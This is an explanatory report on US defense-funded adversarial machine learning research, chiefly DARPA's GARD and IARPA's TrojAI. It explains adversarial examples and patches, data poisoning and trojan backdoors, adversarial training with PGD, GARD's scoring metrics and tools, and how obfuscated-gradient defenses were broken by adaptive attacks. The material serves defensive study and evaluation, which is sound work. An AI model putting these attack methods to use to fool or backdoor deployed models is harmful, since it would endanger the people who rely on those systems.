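# What defense-funded adversarial machine learning research achieved and left unsolved

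## What problem were the defense programs set up to solve?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make machine learning models fail, and of ways to stop them. A machine learning model learns its task from examples. To teach a model to recognize stop signs, a training procedure runs through thousands of labeled photographs and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. This method works well, but even the model's builders cannot say exactly which features of a picture its answer depends on. By the late 2010s researchers had found many ways to exploit this, either by altering a model's inputs or by tampering with the examples it learns from.

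Two US agencies started programs on the problem in 2019. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside teams to do high-risk research for the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies. DARPA's main program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with deceptive inputs and corrupted training data. IARPA's program, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), dealt with hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the military worried that someone could put a specially computed sticker on a tank and cause image-scanning software to label it a school bus or miss it altogether.

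### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In a much-cited case from DARPA's launch announcement for GARD, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a model classified a visually altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would have no trouble reading it. A self-driving car that acted on that output would accelerate past the stop sign.

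How dangerous this is depends on the attacker, so researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA's solicitation for bids, distinguished three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker can only send in inputs and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, or "blind" attack, the attacker knows little about the model and cannot query it, and typically develops the attack on a substitute model in the hope that it will also work on the target. DARPA considered transfer attacks neglected and important, since keeping a model secret does not prevent them.

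Most of the early research dealt with attacks on finished models, in which the attacker alters the input. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, tampering with the training data and so changing what the model learns. This can create a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

An attacker can edit the image file after the camera has produced it, which is a digital attack, or change the scene itself, which is a physical attack. One physical method is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that makes a vision model err when the pattern is in view. Physical attacks are harder to carry out because the pattern has to work from different distances and in different light. But they need no access to the computer, and DARPA pointed out that they bypass any defense that guards only the data already inside the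 system. The agency also wanted teams to count the attacker's time and computing power, which researchers often treated as unlimited in published attacks.

A claim that a model is "robust" means little without specifying what the attacker knows and can do. A model that reads signs might withstand a stranger who puts a sticker on a sign but fail completely against an insider who has a copy of its weights.

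### Budgets and proofs

For digital images, researchers usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make by some stated measure of distance. A common choice is 8/255 per pixel. A digital color image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and this budget lets the attacker move every one of those numbers up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule is

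|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every number i in the image.

Most people would not notice the difference, but such small changes can still alter a model's answer because there are so many of them. A picture 224 pixels on a side holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A toy classifier might multiply each number by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, add up the products, and answer "stop sign" if the sum is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every number that has a positive weight and raise every number that has a negative one, each by 8/255. Together, these changes can lower the sum by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the sum by only about 0.01. Because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would practically never produce, resistance to ordinary noise is poor evidence of resistance to attack.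 DARPA left general noise robustness out of GARD.

It is also easy to prove when the toy classifier is safe from attack. No allowed change can lower its score by more than 4.7, so we know without trying any attacks that a stop sign photograph scoring 6 will still be classified correctly, while the attack can flip the answer for one scoring 3. Real image classifiers pass their inputs through many layers of nonlinear steps, and no such one-line formula gives their worst case. Checking every allowed image is also infeasible, because with 17 permitted values for each number, there are up to 17^150,528 images, a figure with more than 185,000 digits.

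Researchers report two quantities. Empirical robustness is the accuracy that remains under the strongest attacks tried so far. Certified robustness is the accuracy proved to hold against every attack within a stated budget. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 unaltered photographs right, still gets 50 right under the best known attack, and is proved to get at least 35 right under any attack within the budget. Its true worst case is between 35 and 50. Better attacks can only lower the upper figure, and better proof techniques can only raise the lower one. The attack most likely to lower the upper figure is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defense. Some GARD teams wanted both kinds of robustness. Maryland Today's report on a $3.1 million award to the University of Maryland describes a search for defenses with empirical strength and mathematical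 guarantees.

Neither figure measures robustness to attacks outside the budget. A sticker 50 pixels on a side covers only about 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, but it can change those pixels completely, even from black to white. A perfect score at 8/255 therefore does not measure how well a model resists stickers.

### The state of the field in early 2019

This narrowness was one of DARPA's main complaints when it issued the GARD solicitation on February 12, 2019. Researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defenses in an arms race that the attackers were winning. Over time, new attacks needed less knowledge of the target and worked better against countermeasures. DARPA wrote that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic", with a growing sense that building an effective defense might be much harder than designing a new attack. Some theoretical work suggested that deep neural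 networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition, would always have adversarial examples.

DARPA blamed much of the problem on how people built defenses. Most defenses were reactions to particular attacks. A team would block a published attack and report success, and then someone would adjust the attack to get around the defense. DARPA would not fund research aimed only at specific attacks and asked instead for defenses against whole classes of threat.

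It did make an exception in its criticism for adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to answer them correctly. In the form that DARPA had in mind, training becomes a contest between two optimizations:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, δ for a change within the budget, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is bad. The inner step searches for the change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. The aim is to withstand any attack within the budget, not just one published algorithm.

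DARPA named two drawbacks of this approach. First, training is slow because the search has to run repeatedly. If each search takes ten steps, and each step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as long. Second, the defense protects only against changes that are small by the measure the developer chose in advance. An attacker who makes another kind of change, such as adding a sticker, can still fool the model. DARPA still suggested one version, the "Madry defense", as a baseline that new defenses should beat.

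The testing was narrow too. Most researchers worked on a single task, assigning labels to still images, and often used datasets too simple to reveal much about large systems. DARPA knew of no published physical attacks on audio models. It judged that the usual measures of robustness were often simplistic and had little to do with security.

A solicitation is also a case for spending money, so DARPA had a reason to portray existing work as inadequate. Still, its complaint about defenses that fail outside their design conditions is specific, and it acknowledged the merits of adversarial training. DARPA's ambitions are harder to reconcile with its diagnosis. Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first program manager, said in DARPA's launch announcement that "we must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived." If the theorists were right that adversarial examples are inevitable, no program could deliver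 that. Parts of the solicitation set more attainable goals. DARPA asked for theory relating a defense's performance to the threat and the available resources, and for an account of which defense works best in which situation.

### The programs

GARD dealt mainly with attempts to deceive a model, whereas TrojAI dealt with models that might already be compromised when their users receive them. *TrojAI*, IARPA's official program page, uses the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because the model behaves correctly whenever the patch is absent, and a clever attacker would pick a trigger that rarely appears by chance.

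IARPA doubted that developers could keep their training data clean, since they increasingly relied on huge public datasets that nobody could monitor. Many also adapted a model that someone else had put online to their own task, and a trojan might survive the adaptation. IARPA therefore wanted software that could detect a trojan in a finished model before anyone deployed it. DARPA also encouraged GARD teams to defend against backdoors from poisoned data, so the two programs overlapped.

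Three smaller efforts took on neighboring problems:

- IARPA's Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) was about privacy. According to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019), it aimed at models that would not reveal their training data, for example to an attacker who tries to reconstruct the data from the model's outputs or to find out whether a particular record was in it. DARPA had ruled such attacks out of scope for GARD.
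- DARPA's Quantifying Ensemble Diversity for Robust Machine Learning (QED for RML) concerned groups of differing models that answer together. There was evidence that such groups resist attack better than single models, but little theory to explain it, and DARPA wanted to know which kinds of diversity could support formal guarantees.
- Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) started from the attack. The goal in DARPA's *RED* was to work out automatically which tools had produced an adversarial input or a piece of falsified media, as a clue to who was behind it.

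| Program | Sponsor | Main public dates | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAILS | IARPA | Draft call December 2018; meeting for bidders February 2019 | Leaks of training data |
| GARD | DARPA | Call February 2019; planned start December 2019, for 48 months; public release of tools December 2021; wind-down in fiscal 2024 | Deceptive inputs and poisoned data |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Meeting for bidders February 2019; call May 2019; proposals due July 2019 | Backdoors in finished models |
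| QED for RML | DARPA | Call under an 2018 program announcement; now complete | Theory of model ensembles |
| RED | DARPA | Call July 2020 | Origin of attacks and falsified media |

The public budget figures for GARD are modest. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $6.1 million for fiscal 2019 and a request for $17.2 million for fiscal 2020. For fiscal 2020, DARPA also requested $26.1 million for its program on AI systems that explain their conclusions and $25.6 million for one on the safety of autonomous systems, according to its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019). DefenseScoop reported that DARPA requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the program was ending. Most of these figures are requests, which can differ from what an agency spends.

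DARPA has since returned to the subject. In March 2025, it issued the call for *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a program on the security of battlefield AI. DARPA (2026) also lists adversarial robustness as one of three research areas for its AI Forge program.

### Who gets the credit

Judging what these programs achieved requires knowing which results they funded, and that is often unclear even for the most visible ones. *GARD*, DARPA's official page for the program, credits a set of public tools and data to researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research, but does not specify who made which part or who paid for the work. Turek likewise said in 2024 that some of the new algorithms came from work with both DARPA-funded teams and researchers at Google.

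Companies like these had their own reasons to work on the problem. Intel, which makes the hardware that many AI systems run on, said it had a significant stake in the outcome. It led a GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology and was the prime contractor in the four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. Its researchers might have done some of the same work without DARPA funding, perhaps later or on a smaller scale, but there is no way to confirm this.

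University research is complicated in a different way, because one person often has several sponsors. Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had funding from both a civilian agency and DARPA. UMIACS's *Feizi Funded by NIST to Develop Standard Evaluations of ML Robustness* (2020) reports that in November 2020 the civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was funding a two-year, $387,000 project on measures that would connect empirical and certified defenses. The University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program* describes the DARPA-funded work, which was under RED. The university also had its GARD award. A robustness paper from Maryland in these years could therefore have been supported by any of the three, or by none.

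Large collaborations add to the difficulty. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a report on an internally funded project, lists a paper on robustness certificates for image transformations among its publications. Most of that paper's eight authors are from outside the laboratory. Each author's institution can fairly include the paper in its own list of achievements, so anyone who adds up the lists will count it several times.

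A paper's acknowledgements are the best evidence of its funding, since the authors name their grants there. But they seldom state the amounts or which author or experiment a grant paid for. A mention of GARD shows that the program contributed, but not that the result depended on it. If a paper doesn't mention GARD, its resemblance to the program's goals is no reason to credit the program.

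## What did DARPA's GARD program promise, and what did it deliver?

GARD as a whole can be compared with what DARPA asked for, even where nobody can say who paid for a given paper. In its 2019 solicitation, DARPA set three objectives: a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and a way to test defenses in realistic scenarios. It also set numerical targets that rose steeply over the program's four years.

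The 48-month program had three phases, the first lasting 12 months and the other two 18 months each. In Phase 1, the system under attack would have a single sensor, such as a camera. Phase 2 would add more sensors of the same kind, and Phase 3 would combine different kinds, such as a camera and a microphone. Phase 3 would also introduce defenses that adapt during an attack or collect more data before answering. DARPA planned for stronger attackers too, listing black-box attacks for Phase 2 and white-box attacks for Phase 3. Every team that built defenses had to work on still images as well as sound, video or both, and each phase would include at least one test in the physical world. For images, DARPA wanted datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs.

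DARPA planned to fund several teams to work on theory and defenses, and one team to build a testbed, the shared software for attacking the defenses and scoring the results. No organization could do both, because one that tested its own defense would have a conflict of interest. A government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the tests. Bruce Draper, a computer scientist, took over as program manager shortly before the work began. About two years later, he told Federal News Network that 13 organizations were taking part.

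The theory work had no numerical target. Teams had to write publishable papers and make progress on at least one of four problems: how to measure robustness, what makes a model vulnerable, in which situations a defender can hope to protect it, and what trade-offs protection requires.

### How DARPA planned to score defenses

The main scores compare four accuracies on the same task:

- N is the accuracy without an attack or a defense.
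- P is the accuracy under attack without a defense.
- B is the accuracy under attack with a standard defense.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

DARPA combined these into a Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and a Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. It is 1 if the defense recovers all of the loss and 0 if it recovers none. DIBD is the new defense's recovery divided by the standard defense's recovery, so a value above 1 means the new defense recovers more. DARPA preferred DIBD for comparing scenarios, reasoning that a difficult scenario limits both defenses and the ratio accounts for that.

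A team had to exceed these values:

| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

Suppose that a classifier gets 95% of images right without an attack and 0% under attack. A standard defense brings it back to 44%, and a new defense to 74%. These are illustrative numbers, not a GARD result. The scores are

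DFOM = (74 − 0) / (95 − 0) = 0.78

DIBD = (74 − 0) / (44 − 0) = 1.7

The new defense meets both Phase 1 targets. In Phase 2 it meets the DFOM target but misses the DIBD target, because a DIBD above 2 requires an accuracy above 88%. Even a perfect defense, with M equal to 95, would have a DIBD of only 95/44, or 2.2, so the Phase 3 target of 3 is out of reach here.

In general, if M cannot exceed N, DIBD cannot exceed (N − P) / (B − P), which is 1 divided by the share of lost accuracy that the standard defense recovers. A DIBD above 3 is therefore possible only if the standard defense recovers less than a third of the loss. For the sound and video target of 100, it must recover less than 1%. DARPA may have expected the standard defenses for sound and video to be almost useless, which was a reasonable guess in 2019, when few people had worked on them.

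### Targets that no defense could reach

GARD's testbed, Armory, provides real measurements for trying the formulas. *Scenarios*, part of Armory's documentation, gives N, P and B for several tests. The standard defense is usually compression, which shrinks a file by discarding fine detail and may also discard some of the attacker's changes. DARPA's solicitation had suggested a more demanding baseline, the Madry defense. Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* adds figures for software that follows a pedestrian through a simulated street. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true positions, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

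The "highest possible DIBD" in this table is a calculation from Armory's numbers and assumes that M cannot exceed N.

| Test | N | P | B | Highest possible DIBD | Phase 3 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead photographs, one subtle pattern added to every image | 93% | 6% | 40% | 2.6 | 3 |
| Overhead photographs, patch on up to a quarter of the image | 93% | 23% | 21% | not meaningful | 3 |
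| Actions in video, very small pixel changes | 92% | 0% | 81% | 1.1 | 100 |
| Actions in video, altered border on 15% of the frame | 92% | 0% | 1% | 92 | 100 |
| Pedestrian tracking in video, altered patch in the scene | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 18.5 | 100 |

No defense could have met the Phase 3 target for DIBD in any of these tests. With the subtle pattern on overhead photographs, a DIBD of 3 would require 108% accuracy. With very small changes to video, compression already works so well that a perfect defense would miss even the Phase 1 target of 1.3.

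Compression makes the classifier slightly worse under the patch attack on overhead photographs, so B − P is negative and a good defense gets a very poor score. For example, a defense that restored accuracy to 80% would have a DIBD of (80 − 23) / (21 − 23), or −28.5. The same problem can occur with video. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which cover software that tracks several pedestrians at once, compression lowers the main tracking score under one attack from 0.48 to 0.34.

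DIBD is also very sensitive to small changes in results when the standard defense barely works. The altered-border test used 100 videos, so the 1% for compression is a single video. If the model had missed that one too, B − P would have been zero and DIBD undefined.

These are Armory's public baselines, and the government evaluator may have used others for official scores. DIBD depends heavily on which baseline is chosen and how it is attacked. For the overhead photographs, Armory's developers prepared the attack on the undefended model and then tried the same images on the model with compression. An attacker who took the compression into account might do more damage. If that lowered B from 40% to 20%, the highest possible DIBD would rise from 2.6 to 6.2, and every new defense would look better without having changed. DFOM avoids this weakness because it leaves out the standard defense, and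 it is the more useful score for judging how much protection a defense gives.

DARPA recognized that scores would vary with the images chosen for a test, but its rule for this is ambiguous. It wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of scores from random samples. Read literally, a team could pass if only the best tenth of its samples reached the target. DARPA may instead have meant that nine samples in ten must reach it, which is far stricter. The gap between these two readings would be larger with small test sets. The pedestrian tracking test has 20 videos, and Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports final test sets of 15 to 20 simulated images.

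Besides the two scores, DARPA planned for the evaluator to consider how much the attacker needed to know, how many queries or poisoned examples the attack took, and how much computing and energy the defense used. A defense could reach its targets but need too much computing or energy to be practical.

### The rule on published attacks

The solicitation said GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks" to develop and evaluate defenses, a restriction that could have undermined all of these measurements. Teams were not to invent new attacks to advance their research. If a project had too few published attacks to work with, the government would negotiate a change to the work.

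The rule made results easier to compare by giving every team the same attacks to defend against, and it kept money for defenses from going into new attacks. The list of attacks would also grow, because the testbed team had to add those that came out during the program.

But attacks published before a defense existed could not have been designed for it, so the rule encouraged the same narrow testing that DARPA had criticized in earlier research. A year before the solicitation, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had set a stricter standard. It argued that a strong defense must hold against both existing and future attacks within its threat model, so anyone who proposes a defense must test it with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defense. If they change the defense, they need a new adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020)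 applied this standard to thirteen defenses. The researchers read each defense's paper for possible weaknesses and then built an attack for that defense.

GARD's testers moved away from the rule, at least on paper. By June 2020, Armory listed "black-box, white-box, and adaptive attacks" for its tests of overhead photographs and speaker identification. If the program started in December 2019 as planned, this was still Phase 1, well before DARPA intended to introduce white-box attacks. By July 2021, Armory also listed adaptive attacks for video, speech recognition, satellite images and object detection.

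Armory's developers also built several attacks of their own, such as the altered video border and patches whose colors match a scene's lighting. DARPA's original rule allowed the testbed team to adapt published attacks to physical settings and other scenarios. These attacks fit that rule better than an attack designed against one team's defense, which goes beyond adaptation.

The documentation does not show how hard the testers tried. It describes attacks that "will be performed" but gives no results. A later edition of Armory's *Scenarios* still lists adaptive attacks for image and speaker classification but omits them from the descriptions of most other tasks, which could reflect a change in the testing or just shorter descriptions. It is also unclear whether the teams that built defenses were still barred from inventing attacks.

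DIBD would have been unfair to the new defenses if the testers used adaptive attacks on them but ordinary ones on the baseline, because M would come from an attacker who had studied the defense and B from one who had not. In some tests, the testers could not easily run an adaptive attack on the baseline. For example, Armory has no result for the standard image compression under one of its patch attacks, because the developers' version of compression did not let the attack calculate which changes would do the most damage.

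Draper's account to Federal News Network suggests that DARPA expected the algorithms to make sure that "the known attacks don't fool them" and the theory to cover attacks nobody had thought of yet. Without the theory, a good GARD score would show only empirical robustness against a list of attacks, even if the list was long and the testers adapted it well.

### The missing results

DARPA appears never to have published the teams' scores for any phase, or a final report on the program. DARPA's GARD page and a summary that the Pentagon's operational test office posted in May 2022 list the same four public resources, but neither gives results. Armory's documentation has most of what the formulas require, but it lacks M, the accuracy with a GARD team's defense.

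Matt Turek made the main public claim about the defenses in March 2024. He said that GARD "has built state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns, according to the transcript published by CSIS, a Washington research institute (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). He gave no figures and named no defense, dataset or attack.

Turek's claim could be true even if the program's defenses fell far short of the targets. "State of the art" means better than the alternatives, which is roughly what a DIBD above 1 means. In the worked example above, the new defense beats the standard one by 30 percentage points but still gets 26% of images wrong under attack. To meet the Phase 3 target for DFOM, it would have had to get less than 10% wrong.

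The missing scores don't show that the teams failed, since agencies often keep evaluations of contractors private. Individual teams published their own measurements in papers, and some also released their defenses. Intel Labs put the code and trained models for its and Georgia Tech's GARD submissions online, so outsiders can attack those defenses themselves. But GARD could compare every team against the same attacks, which separate papers could not. Without the program-wide scores, nobody outside the program can say how many teams, if any, met the Phase 3 targets.

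Draper's expectations were more modest than the program's name suggested. In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast episode *How to secure AI systems*, Draper did not think it possible "to come up with one defense that will be perfect forever." Draper expected developers to keep installing the best current defense and replacing it when attackers got past it. That is a sensible way to run security, but it gives up much of what DARPA had hoped for at the launch.

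Draper also said that researchers were getting better at defending and testing models but still lacked a deep theoretical understanding of the threats and their limits. Draper contrasted this with encryption, where an engineer can choose a longer key and know roughly how much security it adds. Machine learning had no equivalent, Draper said, and there was "still a long way to go." By its manager's account, GARD had not yet met the first of its three objectives with about a year left in the program.

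### The tools

GARD's third objective, a way of testing defenses, has the clearest public results. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced the release of a testbed, a toolbox, a dataset and teaching materials. Draper explained the release by pointing to cryptography, where researchers had found that a technology improves when anyone can try to break it.

The defense contractor Two Six Technologies developed Armory under a DARPA contract. To run a test, a user writes a configuration file that names the dataset, model, attack and defense. Armory loads them into a container, a sealed software environment that behaves the same way on any computer. It then runs the attack and saves the scores. Attacks and defenses share a common format, so a researcher can swap in another attack without rewriting the defense. This setup makes it much easier for someone else to repeat a result or compare two defenses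 on the same test.

Armory's scenarios also go well beyond labeling still images, which had dominated earlier research, to include speech recognition, pedestrian tracking, and satellite images that combine radar with ordinary light. Each scenario has a threat model. For the satellite images, the attacker has time to prepare, and a person might glance at the images but would not study them. In the poisoning scenarios, the attacker slips altered pictures into the training data for a traffic-sign reader, and the defender must filter them out. Armory measures how often the attack succeeds and whether the filter also discards unusual but legitimate pictures. These tests address DARPA's complaint that existing measures had little to do with security.

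The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) predates GARD, which paid for improvements to it. ART is a library of ready-made attacks and defenses that developers can call from their own programs, and Armory takes most of its attacks from it. IBM started ART and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD "made it better," and DARPA described the added material as datasets, evaluation methods and whole testing processes.

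Google Research supplied the teaching materials, a set of deliberately flawed defenses that DARPA called "test dummies." Each uses a common idea that looks promising but that experts know how to defeat, and students must evaluate the defense properly to find the flaw. This is good training for people who build defenses, because researchers often believe a method works against many attacks and then find that a slight variation defeats it. It also gives them practice in the kind of attack design that DARPA had originally ruled out for its teams. The fourth resource, the APRICOT dataset, contains photographs of printed adversarial patches.

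Draper told Open Source Initiative that university partners had produced most of the algorithms, while companies such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six had done most of the work on testing. Draper wanted the tools to outlast DARPA's funding, which would stop in 2024. By then, an international community of volunteers and companies was supposed to be able to maintain them on its own, with IBM looking after ART and Two Six Armory.

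It is hard to tell how far that happened for Armory. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a page that tracks open-source software, shows 2,030 contributions to the original code, but none in the most recent year it covers. Most of the leading contributors used company email addresses. The developers had moved their work elsewhere, so the lack of recent contributions doesn't mean they abandoned the project. A notice on the page directs everyone outside GARD to a newer version called armory-library.

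### The handover to the Pentagon

The newer version came out of the Pentagon's own testing program. The Defense Department had formed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022 to spread AI through the military, and DefenseScoop reported that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to it. The budget documents had scheduled such transfers for fiscal 2024, GARD's final year. DARPA's $10 million request for that year was its last for GARD. The timing was close to the original 48-month schedule, so the end of the money does not suggest that DARPA had lost faith in the program. (It did go on to fund a different kind of work, which put more weight on attacking complete systems.)

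Within CDAO, the tools went to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops software for testing AI models. According to *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, one of the companies involved, military programs had each been building their own test tools, with little assurance that the tools would work together or were mature enough to use. JATIC was meant to solve this problem, and it was under way before GARD ended. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a set of slides from August 2022, outlines a plan for compatible software that could test many types of model.

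According to Two Six Technologies' *open source strategy*, the company made a direct copy of Armory, DARPA's GARD testbed, for JATIC in 2023 and began to rework it with sponsorship from another part of the Pentagon. The copy soon differed radically from the original, and Two Six planned to make it the official next release by the end of that year.

IBM did something similar with ART. It worked with JATIC to create the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART), which emphasizes military uses such as drones and surveillance, according to the DATAWorks conference talk page *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. Although it is called an extension, HEART is a curated subset of ART, according to its documentation. Its methods were selected to cover physical and digital attacks, different types of change to the input, and attackers with and without access to the model. HEART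 also records how each assessment was done, follows the same software conventions as other JATIC tools, and has a graphical interface for testers who do little programming.

These changes make sense for the test engineers who would use HEART. Researchers want as many attacks as possible, including obscure ones, but a test engineer with a deadline needs a short list that covers the main threats and a record that someone else can check. However, a model could do well on the short list and still fail against an attack that IBM left out.

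By February 2024, the Pentagon office was presenting both original tools as part of its collection. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists ART and Armory beside software that checks dataset quality, simulates ordinary sensor disturbances, and shows which parts of an image influenced a model's answer. This confirms that the handover took place, but it does not show how often military testers use the tools or what they have found.

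GARD's results do not show whether any military system is now harder to fool. DARPA described the program as basic research, excluded military systems and military datasets from it, and told the testbed team not to imitate any specific system in use. Someone else would have to apply the tools to a real drone or surveillance system. If the test revealed a weakness, the system's developers would then have to install a defense, accept any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, and test the system again. A testing tool can help find the weakness and check the defense, but it cannot fix the system.

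In early 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine mentioned that a related program would focus more specifically on the military. Two years later, Turek told CSIS that CDAO could customize GARD's tools for military needs, but did not name any system in use that anyone had tested or made more robust with them.

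## Did image classifiers get better at withstanding attacks?

Image classifiers have improved a great deal on researchers' shared tests. A leading model from 2017 classified 46% of small photographs correctly under attack, and the current leader classifies 74% correctly. But these tests allow only tiny changes to pixel values, so the scores are poor evidence of security against attackers who can make other kinds of changes.

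GARD's own scores are not public, so the evidence comes from published papers and leaderboards. Most of it concerns CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The usual perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes.

### Adversarial training step by step

The "Madry defense" that DARPA suggested as a baseline for GARD comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). It is a form of adversarial training, and the hard part is finding the most damaging change to each image.

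The search uses the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each number in the image went up slightly. The method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every number in the image by one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
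4. If a number has left its allowed range, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))],

where ∇ₓL is the gradient, α is the step size and Π is the correction in step 4. Take a red value of 120, which the budget allows to range from 112 to 128. The search might start at 123 and use steps of 2. If a higher value keeps raising the loss, the number goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the correction brings back to 128.

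The training procedure then updates the weights as usual, but using the altered image instead of the original. It has to search for a new alteration each time it returns to the same photograph, because the weights have changed and the old alteration may no longer be the most damaging.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven steps of search per image. It got 87.3% of unaltered images right, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, it got 45.8% right. They called this result significant but "still far from satisfactory."

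Accuracy depended heavily on what the attacker knew. It was 64.2% when the attacker prepared the images on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when the attacker used an ordinary network, which is barely below the accuracy without an attack.

PGD can miss the worst allowed change because it only follows the slope from its starting point. To see how much this mattered, the researchers restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiment supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it, and the conjecture has held up well.

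Networks trained against a weaker search, which took a single large step, learned to resist that step but had no resistance to PGD. Some networks were too small to learn the harder task of resisting PGD and put every image in the same class. These findings explain much of the later progress, which came from using larger networks and much more data with the same basic method.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), Google and the Sloan Foundation supported this work, which came out two years before GARD started.

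### Why so many defenses failed

Adversarial training is slow and makes the model worse on ordinary images, so researchers looked for alternatives. Many seemed to work much better, but often only because they made the gradient useless to attackers. Without a gradient that shows which direction raises the loss, an attack's search fails, even though damaging images still exist within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

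"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below the claimed levels.

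One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 became 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually left the row unchanged, so attackers had no useful slope to follow. The defense's designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks held to about the usual limit on pixel changes.

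Athalye and colleagues ran the defended model normally but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone. The model had been trained against a weak attack that could not find the most damaging images, so it had not learned to resist them.

Other defenses used randomness. One resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position before classifying it. A gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the next, but an attacker can average the gradients over many choices, which lowered this defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. NSF, the chipmaker Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation helped pay for the study that tested this attack.

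By 2020, the designers of nearly every new defense tested it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined, at least in part, although most of the designers had already tried such attacks.

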